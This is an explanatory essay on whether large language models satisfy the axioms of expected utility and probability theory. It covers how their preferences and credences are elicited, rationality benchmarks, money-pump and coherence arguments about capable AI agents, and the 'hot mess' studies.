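# Whether large language models are formally rational, and whether rationality grows with capability

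## What formal rationality requires

An agent is formally rational, or coherent, if its preferences, beliefs and choices are consistent with one another. Decision theory and probability theory state the conditions for this consistency as axioms, and researchers have recently begun to test whether large language models satisfy them.

A shopper choosing among three cars can have preferences that the axioms rule out. She prefers the roadster to the coupé because it is faster, the estate car to the roadster because it is safer, and the coupé to the estate car because it is much prettier. Each preference is defensible on its own, but the three cannot form a ranking, because whichever car she puts at the top, she prefers another. The example is slightly adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

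People use the word "rational" in several senses. Sometimes they mean that a person has good goals, and sometimes that her beliefs are accurate, or at least match the evidence. Formal rationality, a third sense, requires only that her attitudes fit together, whatever she wants or believes. The shopper's preferences would still be circular even if she had excellent taste and knew everything about cars.

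### The axioms of preference

Write A ≽ B when an agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B when it is indifferent between them. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed conditions on such preferences in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives them in roughly this form:

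- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some probability p. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the option in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

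All of these requirements can be disputed. Completeness is probably the hardest to defend as a requirement of rationality. It is not obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, and many philosophers would let an agent leave them unranked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that the gaps in an agent's ranking could be filled without violating any other requirement.

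Transitivity has critics too. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that when different features matter in different comparisons, as with the cars, there may be no reason to expect a consistent order. John Broome would reply that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with. A more familiar defence is practical. An agent with circular preferences is exposed to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to it but together leave it worse off by its own standards.

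Continuity implies that people would risk death for $10 if the chance of dying were small enough. They do this when they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped, even though the idea sounds outrageous. But Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options, so a questionnaire of any realistic length can test the axiom only loosely.

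Suppose an agent prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If both prizes then depend on first winning a coin toss, with nothing for the loser, the options become a 50% chance of $40 and a 25% chance of $100. Independence requires the agent to still prefer the $40 option, because the toss adds the same 50% chance of nothing to both. People often violate this axiom. The French economist Maurice Allais devised lotteries in the 1950s that show this, and decision theorists still disagree about whether such choices are irrational or the axiom is wrong.

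### What the utility theorem delivers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, that is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

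Theorists call this a representation theorem. It shows that an agent whose comparisons meet a list of conditions acts as if it were maximising a single quantity, though the agent need not calculate anything. Some philosophers hold that this quantity, utility, corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as a convenient summary of preferences. Researchers can test the axioms without settling that disagreement.

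Utilities come from preferences over lotteries. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, we can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then find the lottery between those two that she considers exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, so we could instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, which would put Bangkok at 4 and make the new scale 4u + 1. In general, u is unique up to positive linear transformation, which means that any other function representing the same preferences has the form au + b, with a greater than zero, just as Fahrenheit can be computed from Celsius.

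The utilities of different agents therefore can't be compared directly. Someone else might also place Bangkok three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff but care far less about holidays.

Evidence that an agent ranks sure outcomes consistently is not yet evidence that it maximises expected utility. If its preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, some assignment of numbers will preserve their order, but so will any other assignment with the same order, so averages over these numbers are meaningless. For example, suppose one pair of outcomes is assigned 2 and 4, and another pair 0 and 5. A fifty-fifty lottery over the first pair averages 3, and one over the second averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, but the second lottery now averages 5 and ranks above the first.

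Expected utility is also different from expected money. The 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 on average, but an agent can coherently take a sure $40 instead. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of the number of dollars it receives. This function is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The sure $40 then has a utility of about 6.3, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent maximises expected utility by taking the $40, and would do so for any sure sum above $25. Economists call such an agent risk averse.

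The axioms exclude certain combinations of choices. If an agent prefers more money to less, it has circular preferences when it prefers a sure $20 to a gamble and the same gamble to a sure $40. Neither choice violates the axioms by itself. A test that marks a model down merely for refusing the option with the higher average payout therefore measures its appetite for risk or its arithmetic, not its coherence.

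### The axioms of probability

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with their probabilities stated. Usually an agent has to supply its own. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability, and the same idea of fit applies: credences should obey the probability axioms, whose definitive treatment the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits to the mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov in 1933. Write Cr(A) for the agent's credence in A, and Ω for the proposition that covers every possibility. The axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states them, are:

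- Non-negativity: Cr(A) ≥ 0.
- Normalisation: Cr(Ω) = 1.
- Additivity: Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B), when A and B cannot both be true.

The probability axioms imply that an agent's credences in A and not-A must sum to 1, because exactly one of the two is true. An agent with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation violates this requirement, even if nobody knows which credence is wrong. Such an agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets, priced at its own credences, that loses it money whatever happens.

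The axioms also forbid being more confident in a claim than in something that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of a person who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. Additivity requires the credence in "even" to equal the credence in "six" plus the credence in "two or four", and credences cannot be negative.

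Evidence comes in through conditional credences. The credence in a hypothesis H given evidence E is Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is not zero. Rearranging gives Bayes' theorem:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E).

Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain today is 0.2, and she thinks that dark clouds appear at dawn on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. Her credence in dark clouds should then be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42, and her credence in rain given dark clouds should be 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. These requirements apply to credences she holds at the same time. Conditionalisation is a further requirement on how her credences change. If she sees the dark clouds and learns nothing else, her new credence in rain should be that 0.43. If it jumped to 0.8 instead, she would violate conditionalisation, even if her credences satisfied the probability axioms both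 before and after the change.

The statistician Leonard Savage joined preferences and credences in 1954. His axioms concern acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, such as going for a walk without an umbrella. If an agent's preferences among such acts satisfy the axioms, the agent ranks the acts by expected utility under a single probability function and a utility function that is again unique up to positive linear transformation. In principle, then, choices reveal beliefs. For example, someone who would rather have a prize depend on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

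### Coherent and badly wrong

Coherence and accuracy are connected. One way to measure an agent's accuracy is by the squared distance of its credences from the truth, where a lower score is better. The earlier agent, with credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, scores 0.1525 if the proposition is true and 1.0525 if it is false. An agent with credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, does slightly better in both cases, scoring 0.15125 or 1.05125. Philosophers have generalised this into an argument for the probability axioms: for any incoherent set of credences, there is another set that is more accurate whichever propositions turn out to be true.

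A coherent agent can still have unreasonable beliefs. Suppose a birdwatcher is about to observe a hundred ravens. She assigns credence 0.01 to all hundred being black and the next one also being black, 0.09 to all hundred being black but the next one not, 0.60 to the hundred not all being black but the next one being black, and 0.30 to neither. These credences sum to 1, and her total credence that the next raven after the hundred will be black is 0.61. She then sees a hundred black ravens and conditionalises correctly, so her credence that the next will be black falls to 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1. She followed the rules at every step, so the problem is her starting credences. Objective Bayesians want extra rules to exclude starting credences like hers, while subjective Bayesians hold that rationality requires only that starting credences be coherent.

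Formal rationality doesn't restrict an agent's aims either. An agent that wants to poison as many wells as it can, and ranks its plans by the expected number of wells poisoned, satisfies every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. Andrews points out that a language model that meets all the axioms of subjective expected utility behaves in line with some well-defined prior and utility function, but "both could be terrible". A high coherence score is therefore no evidence that a model is safe or well informed, and if its aims are bad, coherence may make things worse.

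Full coherence is also unattainable. It requires credences that sum to exactly 1 and certainty about every logical truth, however long its proof. Every human fails to meet that standard, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of idealization. It is therefore more informative to ask how far an agent falls short of coherence, and whether better agents come closer, than to ask whether an agent is coherent.

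### Language models, scale and capability

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to produce an answer.

Developers build these systems in stages. They first train a base model on a vast body of text, with prediction as the only objective. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions of the same sort, as on an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, using example answers, feedback on its outputs or rewards for completing tasks. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak,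 Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests several families of models on the four preference axioms and compares models with and without this mode.

Scale is the size of a model, in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), or of its training, in data or computation. Capability is how well the model performs tasks, which researchers usually summarise with benchmark scores. The two are easily confused because larger models have tended to be more capable, but better data, better post-training or a reasoning mode can also raise a model's scores without adding parameters. Qwen3-4B, for example, the model on which Tak and colleagues estimated utilities, has only about four billion parameters but has a reasoning mode. If coherence rises with the number of parameters within one family of models, that does not settle whether it rises with capability. It settles even less about the coherence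 of frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, because they differ from small models in their post-training and reasoning as well as in their size.

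## What counts as a language model's preference, belief or choice

The axioms constrain preferences and credences, but a language model produces probabilities for the next token. Anyone testing a model against the axioms first has to decide which of its outputs, if any, count as preferences or credences.

### Which models the norms apply to

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that whether the norms of rationality apply to a language model depends on how developers trained it. The paper calls a toaster arational because these norms don't apply to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks norms that do apply to her.

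Hofweber and colleagues argue that an internal state counts as a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it does. A base model is trained to predict text well, and a false picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, even granting that their internal states represent the world. They also argue that base models should not be required to be consistent, because they learn from text in which people constantly contradict each other, while humans learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

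Post-training can turn a model's internal states into beliefs. If human raters reward truthful answers, representing the truth becomes part of those states' function. The same could hold for a model connected to a camera, or one whose developers chose its training text for being true. These models are required to be logically consistent. They are also required to follow the probability axioms, because the accuracy argument for the axioms applies to any agent that aims at truth.

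The link to truth is the weakest step. Raters reward what they believe is true, which may be wrong, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that this may not be close enough. They also point out that two standards apply to a post-trained model. If it contradicts itself, it may be failing at rationality or accurately imitating inconsistent text. To tell which, a researcher would have to train a model from scratch on text of known consistency. Hofweber and colleagues describe early work of this kind, in which a model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training data was.

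They don't extend the argument to Bayesian updating because, they say, nobody has explained what evidence would be for a language model. Editing or retraining a model changes it from outside, and the model isn't responding to reasons. This argument seems too quick, because a model that reads a new document in its prompt has received something very like evidence. A researcher can compare the model's answers with and without the document.

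*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises a more radical objection. It argues that training consists entirely of learning to predict tokens, so any beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. This describes base models better than assistants, which developers also reward for good answers. The inference is doubtful even for base models, because a system's beliefs need not be about what it was trained or selected to do. People have beliefs about the weather, although natural selection favoured brains that helped them leave more descendants.

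Researchers can test models without settling what counts as a preference, belief or choice. They can find inconsistencies without deciding which norms apply, though those norms determine whether an inconsistency is a failure. A trading agent that accepts circular trades loses money even if it has no beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes the similarly practical view that belief is a useful concept for these systems if the beliefs researchers elicit predict what the systems do.

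### From a token probability to a credence

A credence attaches to a proposition, while a next-token probability attaches to a piece of text in a context. Suppose a model gives "France" a probability of 0.9 after the words "Paris is the capital of". Some of the remaining 0.1 may go to continuations such as "the French Republic" or "fashion", so it needn't reflect doubt about geography.

Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and looking at the probabilities of its possible answers. The probability of "yes" alone would understate the credence, because the model might say "yeah" or "indeed". So they add up the probabilities of all the answers that express assent, and call the total as(p). This is still too low, because the model might dodge the question. They therefore add up the dissenting answers too, call that total ds(p), and define the credence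 as the share of assent among the answers that take a side:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to answers that assent to p, 0.15 to answers that dissent and 0.25 to answers that decline to comment, its credence in p is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. A suggested practical approximation is to count only the words "yes" and "no".

The definition doesn't require a model's credences to be coherent. The same model might have a credence of 0.35 in not-p when asked separately, and then its credences in p and not-p would sum to 1.15. The definition also covers only what the model reveals in its answers, so it would assign the wrong credences to a model that lies.

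*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a model's output probabilities are its beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model continuing a story about a coin toss should reproduce how often people write "heads", which may have little to do with the coin. A model asked to predict the toss should say "heads" every time, because it will then be right 60% of the time, whereas saying "heads" only 60% of the time would make it right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "heads" towards 1, even in a model that represents the bias perfectly. The model should answer 60% only if it is asked for the probability.

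Reading a model's credences from the probabilities it gives to its answers can make a coherent model look incoherent. If a researcher asks a model separately whether a fair die will land on one, on two and so on up to six, the best short answer is "no" each time. If post-training has taught the model to give the best answer with near certainty, its measured credence in each face will be close to 0, and the six will sum to nearly 0 when additivity requires 1. The model might still state one in six for every face if asked for the probability.

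Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers should ask for probabilities explicitly, unless they train a separate estimator. Their paper is a position paper, so it shows how the two quantities can differ but not how much they do in any particular model.

### Many characters, fitted utilities and loose words

A definition of credence assumes that the credences belong to a single holder. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is better understood as playing a character than as having views of its own. In a game of twenty questions, a model that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the final reveal is rerun several times, the model may name different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers. The pseudonymous writer janus had made a related argument in the 2022 essay "Simulators",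 that the model is a simulator and only the characters it simulates can be agents.

Post-training weakens this objection, because developers train the model towards a single assistant character, though how stable that character is remains an empirical question. Researchers can also hold the prompt fixed and test one character at a time. Otherwise, they may find an incoherence that none of the characters has. Suppose a model plays three characters equally often, and they rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Each ranking is transitive, but across many samples the model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. If someone deploys the model as a trader, a money pump can still exploit it, because the mixture of characters makes the trades.

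Another worry is that coherence is too easy to achieve. We can describe any finished record of choices as maximising utility by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs made a similar point in 2014. Even the shopper with circular preferences over cars becomes consistent if we treat "the coupé when the alternative was the estate car" and "the coupé when the alternative was the roadster" as different outcomes.

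Inconsistent choices can be made to look consistent only if we describe the outcomes after seeing the choices. If researchers fix the list of outcomes in advance, the choices can easily fail to form a consistent ranking. Ten options make 45 pairs, and if a coin toss settled each pair, the chance of a consistent ranking would be 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million. With three options the chance is three in four, so very small tests show little. A fitted utility function is more credible if it also predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices in 2025 can reasonably be held to this standard.

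In *The Rationality of the Language Machines* (2026), the computer scientist Benjamin Recht makes the more basic objection that mathematical rationality requires unambiguous language, while natural language is always ambiguous and evolving. Savage distinguished between a small world, for which someone has listed the relevant states and outcomes, and the large world in which people live. Conversation happens in the large world, and people can reasonably disagree about which small world should represent it.

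These tests are still informative when their wording is clear. "A 50% chance of $100" leaves little room for interpretation, and psychologists have long asked people about such gambles. With looser wording, a researcher may be unable to tell incoherence from a difference in interpretation. If a model gives "heavy rain tomorrow" a 40% chance and "a lot of rain tomorrow" a 55% chance, its credences may conflict, or it may count more kinds of weather as "a lot of rain". A difference in interpretation is a less likely explanation if the inconsistency persists across many rewordings.

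### Ways of reading an attitude off a model

Elicitation is the procedure researchers use to infer a model's preference or credence. The main methods differ in their assumptions and in what access to the model they need. A closed model is one whose developer offers its outputs as a service but keeps its internal workings private.

| Method | What the researcher records | Main assumption | Access needed |
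|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | The logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", or to "A" and "B" | The probability of a word tracks the strength of an attitude | Log-probabilities, which closed models often withhold |
| Stated numbers | A percentage or rating the model writes down | The number reflects what guides the model's other answers | Text output only |
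| Repeated sampling | How often each answer appears when the same prompt runs many times | Variation between answers reflects uncertainty or weak preference | Text output, at the cost of many queries |
| Forced choice | Which of two options the model picks when it cannot abstain | The model has a preference to report | Text output only |
| Behaviour in a task | What the model does when its actions have consequences in the task | The researcher knows how the model understands the options and goals | A task environment; text output or tool use |

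Log-probabilities give a precise figure from one query, but they are harder to use when a model reasons before answering, even if the developer supplies them. Once a model has written several paragraphs concluding that the answer is yes, the probability of "yes" is close to 1 because of that text. A researcher would need to average over many separate chains of reasoning to see how uncertain the model was at the outset. This problem affects measures such as the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which uses token probabilities to check whether beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires.

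Repeated sampling approximates the same probabilities without special access, but it is noisy. With 100 samples, the standard error on an answer that appears half the time is five percentage points, so a gap of 0.05 between two estimated credences is weak evidence of a real difference. Also, a model that always gives its best guess, such as "heads" for a coin biased towards heads, will look certain. Asking the model to state a probability avoids that problem, but the stated numbers may not sum to 1, and a model may write "70%" because people often write "70%".

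Forced choice prevents a model from reporting that it has no preference. A model that can't rank two outcomes will still pick one, so its preferences look complete whether or not they are. The pick may depend on something irrelevant, such as which option came first. Researchers can detect this by asking in both orders. If the model chooses the first option each time, its answers show the effect of position and don't reveal how it ranks the outcomes. Researchers then have to decide whether to record indifference, incompleteness or noise, and their decision affects how coherent the model appears.

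Behaviour in a task is closest to what people usually care about in an agent, but it is the hardest evidence to interpret. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely or may just hate getting wet. Savage's theorem can separate beliefs from desires only given a rich pattern of choices, which a single task rarely supplies. Using several methods on the same model is therefore informative. If the results disagree, either at least one method is not measuring a stable attitude or the model has no stable attitude to measure.

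### Knowing decision theory and conforming to it

People can know decision theory and still violate it. When Allais first presented his lotteries to Savage, Savage made choices that broke his own axioms, though he later changed his mind on reflection. Someone who has never heard of transitivity may also never violate it. Language models are trained on a lot of decision theory, and Recht notes that they will readily state its principles or program a Bayesian decision engine. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice get neither the principles nor the program, so the chatbot's knowledge of the theory doesn't tell them whether the advice follows it.

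Early benchmarks mostly measured knowledge. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divided economic rationality into many fine-grained elements and scored 14 models of various sizes on them. Its transitivity questions supply the preferences in the prompt. A question in this style might be "Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice. Would she choose tea or juice?" The answer is tea whatever the model's own preferences are. A model with circular preferences, or with none, can get full marks, so a right answer is no evidence that the model's own choices are consistent.

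The benchmark's item on the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue outcomes that are certain, instead compares two of the model's own choices, as Allais's lotteries do. This makes it much closer to a test of formal rationality.

*STEER-ME* (2025), the successor to that benchmark, covers 58 elements of microeconomic reasoning and 27 models. It generates new questions, which reduces the risk that models have trained on the answers. Its problems about supply and demand still test whether a model can work out the answer.

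Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, cast a wider net. Their main comparison covers 20 models from 2022 to 2024 and combines three quite different kinds of item:

- Self-report scales, on which the model rates its agreement with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings".
- Reasoning problems with a correct answer. One asks when a patch of lily pads that doubles daily covered half a lake, given that it covers the whole lake on day 48 (the answer is day 47).
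- Games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which copies of a model play each other and score higher the closer they come to the theoretical equilibrium.

Each result becomes a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most rational. Several of these scores have little to do with coherence. The self-report prompts include the instruction "act like a participant in this survey", so the answers describe a character at least as much as the model. The scoring also rewards particular attitudes to risk, which the axioms leave open. On the risk scales, a lower appetite for risk earns a higher score. But a separate loss-aversion item offers a 50% chance of winning $80 and a 50% chance of losing $50, and turning it down lowers the score.

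Zhou and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between model size and rationality, and no strong relationship with the size of the training dataset. The evidence for this correlation is weaker than it sounds because several developers haven't published the sizes of their models, so the comparison relies on estimates, such as about 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. The models also differ in developer and post-training. Reasoning models did not consistently score higher on the cognitive science items. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.77 against 0.68 for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.75 against 0.79 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The human benchmark was 0.58.

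They also checked whether models had memorised the answers to three well-known tests, by changing names and numbers in the questions. Most of the eight models scored about the same on both versions, and GPT-4o scored 0.882 on each. That is decent evidence against memorised answers, but a model that has learned the method will pass both versions, because the changes leave the method the same. In the lily pad question, for example, the lake now takes 24 days to fill, but the lily pads still double every day.

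Learning the theory might still make a model's choices more coherent. In a reasoning mode, the model could detect that its choices are circular and revise them, as Savage revised his. To test this, researchers have to give it many choices that individually have no right answer, without prompting it to consider the axioms, and check whether its answers are consistent with each other.

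## Why more capable systems might be expected to be more coherent

The main theoretical reason to expect capable systems to be coherent is that incoherence can be costly. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro put forward an argument of this kind in 2007, and others in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have developed it since. In its simplest form it runs:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is open to sure losses, by its own standards.
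2. Sufficiently capable agents notice sure losses and avoid them.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

### A money pump that survives foresight

Suppose a shopper prefers a roadster to a coupé, an estate car to a roadster, and a coupé to an estate car, and would pay a cent for any swap she prefers. If she owns the coupé, a dealer can swap it for the roadster, then the roadster for the estate car, then the estate car for the coupé, charging a cent each time. She then has the car she started with and is three cents poorer, so a thousand rounds would cost her $30.

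This pump works only if she doesn't look ahead. If she knows that the dealer will make these three offers and will leave once she declines one, she can reason backwards from the last offer. She would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would put her back in the coupé with less money, and she would rather keep the roadster. She therefore makes only the first trade and gets a car she likes better for one cent, which is no loss by her standards.

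Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a version that works even on people who look ahead. Here the dealer announces all the offers at the start:

- She can pay one cent to keep the coupé, and the dealer will leave.
- If she declines, she can swap the coupé for the estate car for free.
- If she declines again, she can swap the coupé for the roadster for free.

If she reached the offer of the roadster, she would accept it. Declining the estate car would therefore leave her with the roadster, so she would accept the estate car, which she prefers. That means declining to pay the cent would leave her with the estate car, and she prefers the coupé even at the cost of a cent. She therefore pays, although she could have kept the coupé for nothing by declining every offer.

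She could avoid exploitation by resolving to decline every offer and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to turn down the roadster at the end while still preferring it, which he considers irrational. If she instead changes her preferences so that the roadster no longer tempts her, he counts this as a success for the argument, because her original preferences were the problem. His second reply is more convincing as a forecast about AI, because an agent becomes more coherent if it avoids exploitation by dropping a preference, but not if it simply keeps to its plans.

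### Incomplete preferences and memory

The coherence argument works only if violating any of the axioms, not just having cyclic preferences, exposes an agent to a sure loss. Its proponents have often cited "coherence theorems" for this claim, but the well-known theorems don't establish it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to expected utility and don't involve losses. Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they constrain credences rather than preferences. The opening premise therefore depends on a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, and these arguments rely on assumptions about how agents choose.

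Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Someone who violates continuity by refusing any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar would also pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk of death. That may be fanatical, but she does get a lower risk of death for her money.

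Completeness matters most because the arguments for the other axioms assume it. Suppose a charity's planning agent is funding programme A, which will teach 100 people to read. Programme A⁻ would teach only 99, and programme B would help ten people reach the age of sixty. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but can't rank B against either. It isn't indifferent between A and B, because then it would prefer B to A⁻.

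Someone offers the agent B in exchange for A. It prefers neither, so it may accept. Someone then offers it A⁻ in exchange for B, and again it may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

But the agent doesn't have to make both trades. It can refuse to choose any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Since it gave up A, it now declines A⁻ and keeps B, which is no worse by its own standards because it doesn't prefer A⁻ to B. As long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this rule protects it from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences, without ever making it act against a preference. The agent can therefore avoid sure losses even though no utility function represents its preferences.

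A simpler rule, to swap only for something strictly better, works less well. Suppose the agent could swap A for B and then B for a programme that teaches 101 people. It would refuse the first swap, because B is not strictly better than A, and so miss a guaranteed improvement.

Gustafsson's argument for completeness excludes memory of this kind. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach (Decision-Tree Separability), so the programme the agent gave up has no bearing on what it is rational to choose now. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this as the critical assumption. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to keep to their plans whenever they don't prefer to deviate. He doubts that rationality requires this, because he can't see what would be irrational about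 deviating when neither option is better.

He may be right about what rationality requires, but the coherence argument is a prediction about what AI systems will do. Remembering a declined offer is easy, and developers could train systems to take it into account. But a language model can follow the rule only if it has access to its past choices. If separate copies of the model handle the two trades, or if software clears the conversation between trades, the charity could still end up with A⁻.

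### Whether capable agents would avoid sure losses

Exploitable preferences harm an agent only if somebody exploits them. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and control things the agent wants. Even then, the exploiter may profit more from fraud, threats or better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against those. Many companies survive fierce competition even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular choices.

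An agent with a detailed picture of the world would need an infeasible amount of computation to maximise expected utility exactly. Developers could also put the effort needed to make a system more coherent into making it better at finance or programming instead. It seems more plausible that competition will remove the inconsistencies that regularly lose money and leave many of the others.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists conditions under which the threat of loss would lead an agent to change itself. The agent must detect the inconsistency, face a likely loss large enough to matter, respond by becoming more coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. A language model in ordinary use doesn't meet the last condition, because it can't change its own weights. Its developers can, but they presumably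 care about coherence only as far as it helps the model do what they want.

It isn't obvious that an incoherent agent should respond to a loss by becoming more coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1 without making a trade it considers bad. It could conclude that it has lost a dollar, or that $1 and $2 are worth the same. In practice it probably also prefers more money to less, which gives it a reason to change something, but no reason to drop one valuation of the apple rather than the other. AI Impacts concludes that agents face some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

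Becoming capable and becoming coherent also seem to take different kinds of work. People become more capable by studying, earning money or making powerful friends, whereas they become more coherent by reflecting on what they really want. Some spend years on this reflection without achieving much else. A system with limited computation faces a similar trade-off between learning about the world and examining itself.

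A good reply is that long tasks require coherence. An agent that spends weeks building a piece of software can't keep changing its mind about what the software is for. But this only implies that the agent is coherent about its task during a successful run. The same model could pursue opposite aims for two users and have circular preferences about matters that neither task involves.

### How training might push language models either way

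A language model's next-token probabilities always sum to 1 because the last step of its computation normalises them. This guarantees coherence only among the continuations of a single prompt. Coherence across prompts, such as between the model's answers to "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?", depends on what the model has learned.

Learning to predict text better could make a model more coherent. A single author is usually more consistent than the internet as a whole, so a good predictor should learn that a narrator who chose tea over coffee in one chapter will probably do so in the next. But this only makes the model consistent with the text it is given, and another prompt may suggest an author with different preferences.

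Training on tasks with right answers, such as mathematics and programming, is a more dependable source of coherence. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and its negation, each correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent. It contradicts itself when exactly one answer is wrong, which has probability 2a(1 − a). Raising accuracy from 80% to 95% therefore reduces the probability of contradiction from 32% to 9.5%, even though nobody rewards consistency.

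This mechanism doesn't apply to choices without a right answer, such as the one between literacy and longer lives. Feedback from human raters might make those choices more coherent. Developers often fit a single numerical score to the raters' comparisons, and the resulting ranking can't be circular, even if the raters' preferences are. But the score ranks answers, so training on it won't necessarily give the model a consistent ranking of the outcomes those answers describe.

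A reasoning mode could also make a model's preferences more coherent by letting it check a new choice against its earlier ones. If each comparison comes in a fresh conversation, the model can't see its earlier choices, so it would have to work out its whole ranking each time. Developers could also train models for coherence.

The main reason to doubt that coherence grows with capability is that base models are trained to predict human writing. People often violate the independence axiom when they choose between Allais's lotteries, and a perfect predictor of their answers would violate it just as often. For a base model, better prediction could therefore mean more human-like incoherence. Post-training might remove such patterns, or preserve them where the raters share them. The case for growing coherence is fairly good for questions of fact, but it is unclear whether preferences should also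 become more coherent.

### The "hot mess" studies

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He tested it with a small survey of scientists he knew.

Four people listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five raters then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour. None of the raters knew the hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

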